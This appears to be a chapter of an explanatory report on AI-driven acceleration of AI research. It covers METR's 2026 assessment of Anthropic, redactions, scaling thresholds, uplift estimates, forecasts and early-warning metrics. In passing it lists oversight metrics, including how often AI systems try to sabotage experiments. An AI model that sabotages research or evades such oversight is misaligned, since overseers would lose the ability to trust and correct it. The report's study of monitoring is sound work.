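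The later scores do not exclude a slower acceleration. If the pace had begun to rise steadily in April 2026 and was on course to double within a year, the increase would have added only about 1.2 points by September. The public record also reflects only the best model from any company, so a company that starts behind can speed up for a long time without affecting it. Claude Opus 4 was four points below the line in May 2025, and Fable 5 was slightly above it in June 2026. Between those dates, Claude scores rose at about 18 points a year while the frontier rose at 14. Public scores are not enough to tell whether Anthropic was copying advances its rivals had already made or its own research was speeding up.

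## METR's assessment of Anthropic, August to November 2026

Public scores cover only the models that companies release. METR, the non-profit evaluator that measures time horizons, was the first outside group to study Anthropic's pace of progress with internal data. Its team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* a week later. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

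### What METR could see and what it could publish

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the main stages of training, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also lists staffing data and employee surveys. METR also learned when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers these dates some of the most useful information,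 because they put models that the public never saw on the same timeline as the released ones. A model can help develop its successor for some time before it appears in any public record.

METR did not try the unreleased models itself and did not ask to, so it relied on Anthropic's measurements of them. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for data.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR could tell readers where material had been removed and whether a finding depended on it. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, even for people who saw all of it.

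A committee of the British Parliament later asked about the basis for the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland declined to provide the full report or the missing information. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions make them hard for others to verify.

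### How firm the doubling is

METR estimated that the pace since October 2025 was twice the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's version of the capability index. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8.

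Anthropic had published nearly the same ratio, 1.86, in April, but that figure depended heavily on Claude Mythos Preview, which might have been a one-off jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the public models alone could still fit this explanation, but the unreleased models rule it out because they continue along the steeper line. The April ratio may therefore have been about right, but the evidence against a one-off jump came only after another half a year of models, some of them visible only inside the company.

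The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative ways of analyzing the data. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case the lower figure could be misleading.

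A jump and a change of pace can also occur together. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum user refitted METR's chart to allow for a jump at Mythos Preview. The slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the change began ten weeks later. These are quick fits to a few noisy points, but they suggest that a sizeable acceleration remains even if Mythos Preview was partly a special case.

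A single slope for the whole year can't show whether the pace was still rising in October. dprkay suspects that the pace was nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached two only recently. Predictions for 2027 based on the estimate would differ greatly depending on whether the pace has just reached two and is still climbing, or reached two a year ago and stayed there.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

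METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the pace first increased. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic removed the reasons for this attribution from the public text.

One part of the reasoning is public. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, did not cause the acceleration. That removes the most obvious alternative explanation but leaves others, such as hiring. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted the explanation.

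Training compute is also only part of the computing power that a company uses. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. He uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45.

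If labour and R&D compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the resulting acceleration, measured on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80 per cent by that share gives about 44 per cent for AI's work as a researcher. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half, and adds that the result does not depend on this formula.

His argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, not on data about what it did. If he is right, METR's guess overstates how much AI has multiplied researchers' work. The feedback loop could still be strong, since Anthropic would have added the computing power because AI had made it more useful. But computing power costs money and takes time to install, so a loop that depends on it has a longer generation time than one that runs on software alone.

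### A threshold at twice the old pace

Anthropic had set itself a threshold for this kind of acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that says which precautions it will take as its models become more capable. As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, the company meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

1. It observes or expects overall capability to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
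2. This is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The threshold is therefore based on the pace of progress, not the reproduction number. An expected doubling is enough to meet it, so Anthropic could in principle give notice before the pace doubled, much as Fermi predicted which layer would make the pile critical before his team built it.

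A limit of exactly two is hard to apply. METR's main range runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so its data could not distinguish a pace slightly below two from one slightly above. The result also depends on the baseline, because the fastest sustained rate before AI helped may differ from the average over METR's comparison period. The second condition is also unclear when AI explains most, but not all, of a doubling.

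### Who knew what, and when

The disagreement over how to recognise such an acceleration began with Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. The report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

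In May METR criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. It also found that a staff survey was weak evidence, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

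The criticism was justified, because someone who checks only whether AI can replace researchers will get the answer "no" throughout the period in which AI is making them more and more productive. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up about four months before the February report came out, although AI may not have been the main cause at that stage.

Anthropic's next report, in August, did address partial acceleration. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, which METR could read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators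 implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording accurately summarized the central estimate. But it left out how close that estimate was to the company's own limit, and it made an uncertain measurement look like a clear negative result.

On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside assessment of the August report. METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The same week, Anthropic told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected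 from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

If METR is right about July, the public learned of the crossing about sixteen weeks late. At twice the earlier pace, that is more than seven months of progress at the old rate. METR published a week after its work at the company ended, so slow analysis explains little of the delay. Most of the delay came earlier, while the relevant figures were in a document the public could not read.

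The delay did no known harm, and a late warning is still useful if the danger is some way off. But any measure of lead time that starts when the company notices overstates how much warning regulators and other outsiders get, because their lead time starts only when the company tells them.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra argues that a doubled pace requires a far larger change inside the company, though doubling may sound modest next to talk of AI automating research. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report.

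She begins with what makes a model more capable. Its effective computing power is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and designs, which count as software progress. Because the two factors multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose software supplied a share s of earlier growth, and training compute keeps growing as it did before. If the total is to grow twice as fast, all the additional growth has to come from software, which must therefore progress faster by a factor of

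1 + 1/s.

This gives 3 if software accounted for half of earlier growth and 2.5 if it accounted for two thirds. Cotra also gets 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Because experiments also need computing power, making researchers more productive speeds up software progress less than proportionally. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing power are about equally important, so software progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experimental computing power follows its old trend, the researcher uplift has to be the square of the increase in software progress, or about 4 to 9.

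That would be enough to double the pace at first. But faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping the pace doubled takes more and more labour. Suppose software used to double every six months and now progresses 2.5 times as fast, so it goes through 2.5 doublings in six months instead of one. In the growth model described earlier, with λ/β at 2, the additional 1.5 doublings require another three quarters of a doubling of labour, which raises the required uplift from 6.25 to about 10.5. With λ/β at 1, it would rise to almost 18.

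Cotra estimates that the present uplift is about tenfold, though she thinks substantially more or less is plausible. Employees at Anthropic report an uplift of about twelvefold from internal models, which is consistent with her estimate, although people are poor judges of their own productivity. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from having ten times as many staff, who would get in each other's way.

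Working through the same steps in reverse shows how little of an uplift is visible from outside. The table doesn't account for easy ideas running out, which would lower the last two columns further over time.

| Researcher uplift | Software progress | Overall pace if software supplied two thirds of earlier growth | Overall pace if it supplied half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
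| 4 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 6.25 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 2.33 | 2.00 |

If AI doubles every researcher's useful work, the overall pace rises by only 21 to 28 per cent. For the earlier index that gains 14 points a year, this adds three or four points in a year, and an outside analyst would need about a year to distinguish the increase from chance. The overall pace doubles only when AI has multiplied each researcher's useful work by six or more.

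This inference depends mostly on the assumption about experiments. If Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power, as Tadepalli thinks likely, the required uplift is smaller. A 2.5-fold increase in both labour and computing power would make software progress 2.5 times as fast, without a sixfold uplift. If computing power did stay on trend, labour and computing power must be fairly good substitutes, because otherwise no amount of AI labour could have doubled the pace. The doubling would then be evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power will hold back the feedback loop.

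Cotra's argument also depends on METR's estimate being about right and on the index reflecting general capability. If the pace were 1.3, the low end of what METR would find unsurprising, software progress would be 1.45 to 1.6 times as fast, and the initial uplift would be only 2.1 to 2.6.

### Why a doubled pace does not show that R is above one

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Whether it compounds depends on R, and a doubled pace is compatible with an R above or below one.

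If R were 0.6, the loop would be subcritical and would eventually multiply the speed of software progress by 1/(1 − R), or 2.5. If software had supplied two thirds of earlier growth, this would double the overall pace. The pace would then stay at that level as long as the number of people and the amount of computing power kept growing as before and AI's share of the work did not change. The survey-based calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which used older models, also gave an R of about 0.6.

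A supercritical loop could produce the same doubling on its way to much faster progress, and in the first year the two cases might be impossible to tell apart. A third possibility is that AI has taken over a single batch of tasks, which raised the pace temporarily, and that progress will slow again as ideas get harder to find.

METR's finding on bottlenecks bears on R more directly than the doubled pace does. Lorica reports that METR found nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If so, R is more likely to rise than to stay the same. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the finding.

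More data of the same kind may not settle the disagreement. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, observes that people who disagree about the automation of AI research start from different assumptions about how that research works. Each side can interpret new evidence to fit its own assumptions, which may make an intelligence explosion hard to detect or rule out in advance.

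### Forecasts made in response

The assessment led some forecasters to change their minds within days. They included the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In the group's 10 November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI alone had raised the pace of progress 1.7-fold (80 per cent of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, is 2^0.8, or 1.74). Progress had reached that pace five months earlier than in their scenario. Less than three months before the forecast, the probability of an acceleration this large by November was below 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model.

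The forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

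| Method | Forecast date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent progress continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported researcher uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| AI's share of research tasks at Anthropic keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Each index point keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| The group's own model, using only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

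The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasts would be, because nearly all of them extend trends from about one year at a single company, and two use employees' reports of their own productivity. The earliest date comes from selecting runs that were improbable under the model. When Lifland and colleagues also required an AI-driven acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, which implies a slower rise than in most of the selected runs, the forecast moved later. They say they could not reach firm conclusions about why the model had been wrong.

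The straight-line forecast assumes no further acceleration, so under it a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 even if R never exceeds 1. A subcritical loop that has doubled the pace of progress can still lead AI to master the necessary tasks sooner, which would also bring forward the point at which R might jump.

Forecasters who had expected less acceleration had more reason to revise their views. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted an increase of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's result, because people at the AI companies had been describing such an acceleration for some time. If the true overall pace were 1.3, the low end of METR's estimate, and AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, AI's part would be about 1.23. That is within Greenblatt's range, so it would have changed few forecasters' minds.

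In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and institutions than on capability. This argument is compatible with METR's estimate, which concerns how fast a company improves its models, not how fast others adopt them. It is less reassuring about the feedback loop itself, because an AI company can adopt its own models without waiting for hospitals, courts or schools to change.

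Their other argument does apply inside the company. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, and research includes many open-ended tasks, such as deciding which question to pursue. METR tested some of these for its 20 November update to its time-horizon work. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If research depends heavily on this kind of judgement, the tasks that AI does badly will limit R, however fast AI gets at the others.

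## Measurements that could show an AI feedback loop early

The pace of progress is a late signal of an AI feedback loop. Ajeya Cotra estimates that Anthropic's pace doubled only after AI had multiplied each researcher's useful work about tenfold. Noticing the loop sooner requires looking at its earlier steps. In the loop, researchers hand work to AI, AI finishes some of it, the company produces more research, the research leads to a better model, and researchers start using that model.

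*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for following these steps. Ten concern how much research AI does or how fast AI improves. The other four concern human oversight, including how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. Chan and colleagues warn that many of the metrics lag because they record work AI has already taken over.

### Staff surveys

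The simplest method is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. A survey costs little, and the results can change within weeks of researchers receiving a new model, but their answers may be very inaccurate.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing which tasks they could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had actually slowed them down by about 20 per cent.

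That result no longer describes current AI. By the following winter, newer models were speeding developers up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). But the trial became harder to run as AI became more useful, and METR could not measure the gain reliably. Some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Others ran several agents at once, so the time they spent on any one task was a poor measure of their speed.

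In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, separately about AI's effect on their speed and on the value of their work. Someone who uses AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of three days has gained a lot of speed, but little value if the project didn't need the chart. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Value is closer to researcher uplift, so a company that asks only about speed will probably overestimate uplift.

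Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample is also unrepresentative, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded.

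Surveys may measure changes in people's gains from AI better than the size of those gains. If everyone overstates their gain by the same factor in two surveys, the ratio between the results is still correct. Respondents put their gain at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, but they gave both answers in 2026, so the 2025 figure depends on memory. The bias may also change over time. Chan and colleagues point out that people who get used to AI may expect more of it and report smaller gains, or stop counting an automated task as part of their job.

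### Lines of code

Companies record code automatically, so they can see a change within days. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 2.5 times as much code per day in the last quarter of 2025 as in 2021–2024, 5.8 times as much in the first quarter of 2026, and eight times as much in the second.

Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used standard economic models to estimate the researcher uplift it implies. In the simplest one,

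researcher uplift = M^β,

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If they spent half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, the uplift is the square root of eight, or 2.8.

This model assumes that researchers still spend half their time coding. In practice, they would shift time to other work, such as planning experiments, if code is a poor substitute for it, and would code more if code is a good substitute. Kwa found that allowing for these shifts hardly changes the answer.

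| How well code substitutes for other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

In the first row, researchers spend so little time coding that AI must have made coding 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. That frees a lot of time for other work. In the last row, the speed-up is much smaller, but it applies to most of their working day.

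The estimate depends much more on β, which Kwa set at one half for simplicity. The simplest model gives an uplift of 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30 per cent of their time coding, and 4.3 if they used to spend 70 per cent.

The new code may also be worth less than the old. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.83 gives 4.4. If AI also helps more with unimportant code than with important code, the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was only 2.5 times the old level. His central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

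An uplift of 2.5 in the spring is far below Cotra's estimate of ten for the autumn. Both could be right if uplift rose quickly over the summer, or if AI helped a lot with work other than coding, which Kwa's figure leaves out. A code count can therefore show that something has changed, but it is a weak guide to how much research has sped up.

### The share of tasks that agents finish

A more direct measure is how much of the work researchers give to AI agents gets done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that agents finished 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 per cent in March.

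A percentage cannot keep doubling, so it is better to follow the ratio of finished to unfinished tasks, much as analysts followed the ratio of Alpha to other strains. This ratio rose from 0.30 to 0.85 in seven months, doubling about every 4.6 months. At that rate, agents would finish 80 per cent of such tasks by late summer 2027, though this is a rough projection from two points.

The average hides large differences between tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that agents failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of the two kinds of task, the success rate would be 52 per cent. If four in five were training-run checks, it would be 68 per cent with the same agents. Changes in the mix of tasks can also hide improvement, because researchers who trust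 their agents more will give them harder work, and the success rate may then stay flat while the agents improve.

It also matters whether an agent finished a task without human help. In an earlier OpenAI report, published in September under the same main title, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded. The report left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. In more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks, a person had stepped in at least once.

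The September report also compares the hours worked by OpenAI's agents and its research staff. Before June, the agents' total was lower. By mid-August it was 3.1 times the staff's, so the agents' hours had been doubling at least every six or seven weeks. An alarm set to go off when the two totals were equal would have sounded that summer. But very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and an hour of agent time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's.

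Of all these figures, the share of finished tasks comes closest to AI's share of research labour, which determines R in the simplest model of partial automation. It could still understate the most important change. If one last task, such as setting the direction of research, limits the pace of the rest, automating it might raise the share of finished tasks only from 95 to 100 per cent. Chan and colleagues note that such a small change in a metric could accompany a dramatic acceleration.

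### Time horizons

METR's time horizons can rise before research speeds up, because they measure what a model can do even if researchers haven't yet reorganised their work around it. They are also one of the few candidate measurements that outsiders can make, although only after a company releases the model.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. METR needed the new set because models had become too good at the old one, where most tasks took people eight hours or less. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, April 2026) had warned that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

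*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how imprecise estimates from the old tasks had become. The best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than ten months of progress at the rate METR was then measuring. There were few long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long they would take a person, because timing skilled people on work that lasts several days is expensive.

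Adding new tasks restores precision but can change the measured trend. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. Measured progress became 22 per cent faster, although no model had changed. In the earlier calculation, a doubling of researcher uplift would raise the overall pace by a similar amount, about 21 to 28 per cent. To distinguish a real acceleration from the effect of new tasks, analysts have to score old and new models on the same tasks.

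Time horizons may also overstate how much research a model can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that the tasks are much cleaner than real work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically. In Forethought's paper on intelligence explosions, Toby Ord compares a time horizon to the engineering measure of average time between failures, which becomes infinite when a machine stops making mistakes. An AI system could reach an infinite time horizon on METR's tasks and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

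### The time for one trip round the loop

Ord would like AI companies to report their generation times as well. Doubling times are easier to estimate from outside, but they combine how long each trip round the loop takes with how much it adds:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(growth per trip).

Suppose one company doubles its AI's research ability every three months, and another quadruples it every six. Both have a doubling time of three months. The second company feeds a better model back into research half as often, and its staff have twice as long to examine each model before the next one arrives. It could also speed up a lot by shortening its cycle, which the first company has already partly done.

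The generation time also affects how out of date a measurement is. If a report takes four months to appear, a six-month loop completes less than one cycle in that time, but a one-month loop completes four.

Generation time has no single value, because an AI company runs many loops at once. Ord expects the fastest loops, such as rewriting the instructions around a model, to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. Reporting only the fastest loop would therefore exaggerate the danger, while counting the months between major releases would miss improvements that the company uses internally. Ord singles out pretraining, in which a model first learns from large amounts of data, and later training on tasks with checkable answers.

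A shorter training run does not prove that AI sped it up, since a company can also train faster by using more chips. Only the company knows the exact dates and the reasons for them. METR has had access to the dates when Anthropic's staff received each model, which is the closest thing so far to an outside measurement.

### Company records

Several of the remaining metrics come from records that companies already keep. Each can signal automation but can also change for other reasons. The last column gives Chan and colleagues' judgement of how sensitive the information is.

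| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Other explanation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed for a given test score | It falls faster than before | Better data or larger training runs | Low to moderate |
| Researchers' working time | They write less code and review more AI output | New company priorities | Low to moderate |
| Computing's share of research spending | It rises | Larger training runs or dearer chips | Moderate |
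| Number of researchers | It falls | Less funding or a change of strategy | Moderate to high |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | The list grows | Written rules may not match practice | Moderate to high |
| Use of computing power | More goes to agents inside the company | Changes in customer demand | High |
| AI's role in major decisions | It grows | Staff may judge its importance differently | High |

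The number of researchers is an especially poor early signal. Until AI can do every task, people who can do the remaining tasks become more valuable. A company may therefore hire more of them as automation advances, and a freeze or fall in hiring could come very late.

Spending can change much sooner. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August. The figure in the November report was $2,400. The rise shows that researchers rely more on agents, but not how much useful work they get for the money. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading the metrics together. If spending on agents rises while researchers spend less time coding, automation is a more likely explanation than a larger training run, which would raise spending without changing how researchers spend their time.

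### How much warning an early alarm gives

Suppose AI's contribution to research doubles every four months, and an alarm goes off when it reaches 10 per cent of the human contribution. Growing from 10 to 100 per cent takes 3.3 doublings, so the alarm comes about 13 months before AI contributes as much as people do.

Not all of that time is useful. The figures have to reach someone who can act on them, and that person then needs time to decide and carry out the decision:

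usable lead time = doubling time × log₂(100% / alarm level) − reporting lag − response time.

A reporting lag of three months and a response time of six months reduce the 13 months to about four. Three months is not a pessimistic assumption, because if METR is right about when Anthropic crossed its threshold, the public found out about four months later. The table shows the usable lead time in months for other alarm levels and doubling times. A negative number means the response comes too late.

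| Alarm level | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3 | 4.0 | −0.4 |
| 10% | 4.3 | 1.0 | −2.4 |
| 25% | −1.0 | −3.0 | −5.0 |
| 50% | −5.0 | −6.0 | −7.0 |

Halving the alarm level gives one more doubling time of warning, whatever the level was before. As with outbreaks, this adds little warning when growth is fast, and faster reporting may help more. If the doubling time is two months, cutting the reporting lag from three months to one adds two months of warning, the same as halving the alarm level.

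The table assumes steady exponential growth, but a feedback loop may shorten its own doubling time. If the first doubling after the 10 per cent alarm takes four months and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the last, AI reaches 100 per cent after 10.4 months instead of 13.3. The usable lead time falls from 4.3 months to 1.4. An analyst who correctly measured the growth rate at the alarm and projected it forward would expect about three times the actual usable lead time.

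An earlier alarm is worth more in this case because the doubling from 5 to 10 per cent would have taken five months. An alarm at 5 per cent would leave 6.4 usable months. The slow early doublings provide most of the warning but are the hardest to measure.

The 100 per cent mark is only a convenient reference point. In the earlier model, R reaches one at that mark if λ/β is 2. If λ/β is 1.07, R reaches one only when AI does about 14 times as much as people, which would take another 15 months at a steady doubling time of four months. This 15-month uncertainty is longer than the lead time from the 10 per cent alarm. An alarm based on AI's contribution can show that the loop is getting stronger, but not when it will become self-sustaining.

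### The price of a sensitive alarm

As with capability scores, a more sensitive alarm goes off more often by mistake. Suppose AI's true contribution is 2 per cent of human labour, and each monthly measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Lowering the alarm level from 10 to 5 per cent gives warning one doubling time earlier, here four months, but raises the chance of at least one false alarm in a year from about 24 per cent to 95 per cent.

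Waiting for two high readings in a row reduces the chance of a false alarm to less than 1 per cent at the higher level and to 39 per cent at the lower one. It also delays the alarm by at least a month, which is a quarter of the time gained by using the lower level.

Repeating a measurement reduces only random errors. The developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points on average, and monthly surveys would probably have repeated the mistake. An alarm set to go off at a reported gain of 10 per cent would have gone off every time, even though AI was slowing the developers down.

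A second measurement is better protection, provided it does not share the first one's errors. Code output and agent hours, for example, would both jump if a company gave its staff a new coding tool, even if the extra code were nearly useless. A trial in which some teams work without AI would avoid that problem, but the people best suited to take part are increasingly unwilling to give up AI.

### Figures that only the companies have

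Outsiders can most easily take measurements such as time horizons, but the models being tested may already have been in use at companies for months. Companies are willing to share staff surveys, which Chan and colleagues rate as low in sensitivity partly because the answers are subjective. Records of where computing power goes and which decisions AI makes are among the most sensitive. A company may also withhold evidence because it could help competitors, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment showed.

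Companies could share sensitive figures as an industry-wide average, which Chan and colleagues suggest for some metrics. This would protect secrets but hide an acceleration at one company. If five companies used agents equally and one doubled its use, the average would rise by only a fifth. Outsiders can estimate total computing power from companies' spending, but those estimates don't show how much of it goes to agents doing research.

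Published figures are also hard to compare because companies define them differently. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects. Anthropic's code figure covers anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, so it would fall if many salespeople started writing small programs. Each company can follow its own trend as long as it keeps its definition fixed. But if one company's figure rose faster than the other's, an outsider could not tell whether that company's feedback loop was stronger.

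Outsiders also have to trust the figures. Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate automation to avoid government intervention. Independent researchers can rerun a benchmark on a public model, but they need access to the company's records to check a count of agent hours or a list of training dates.
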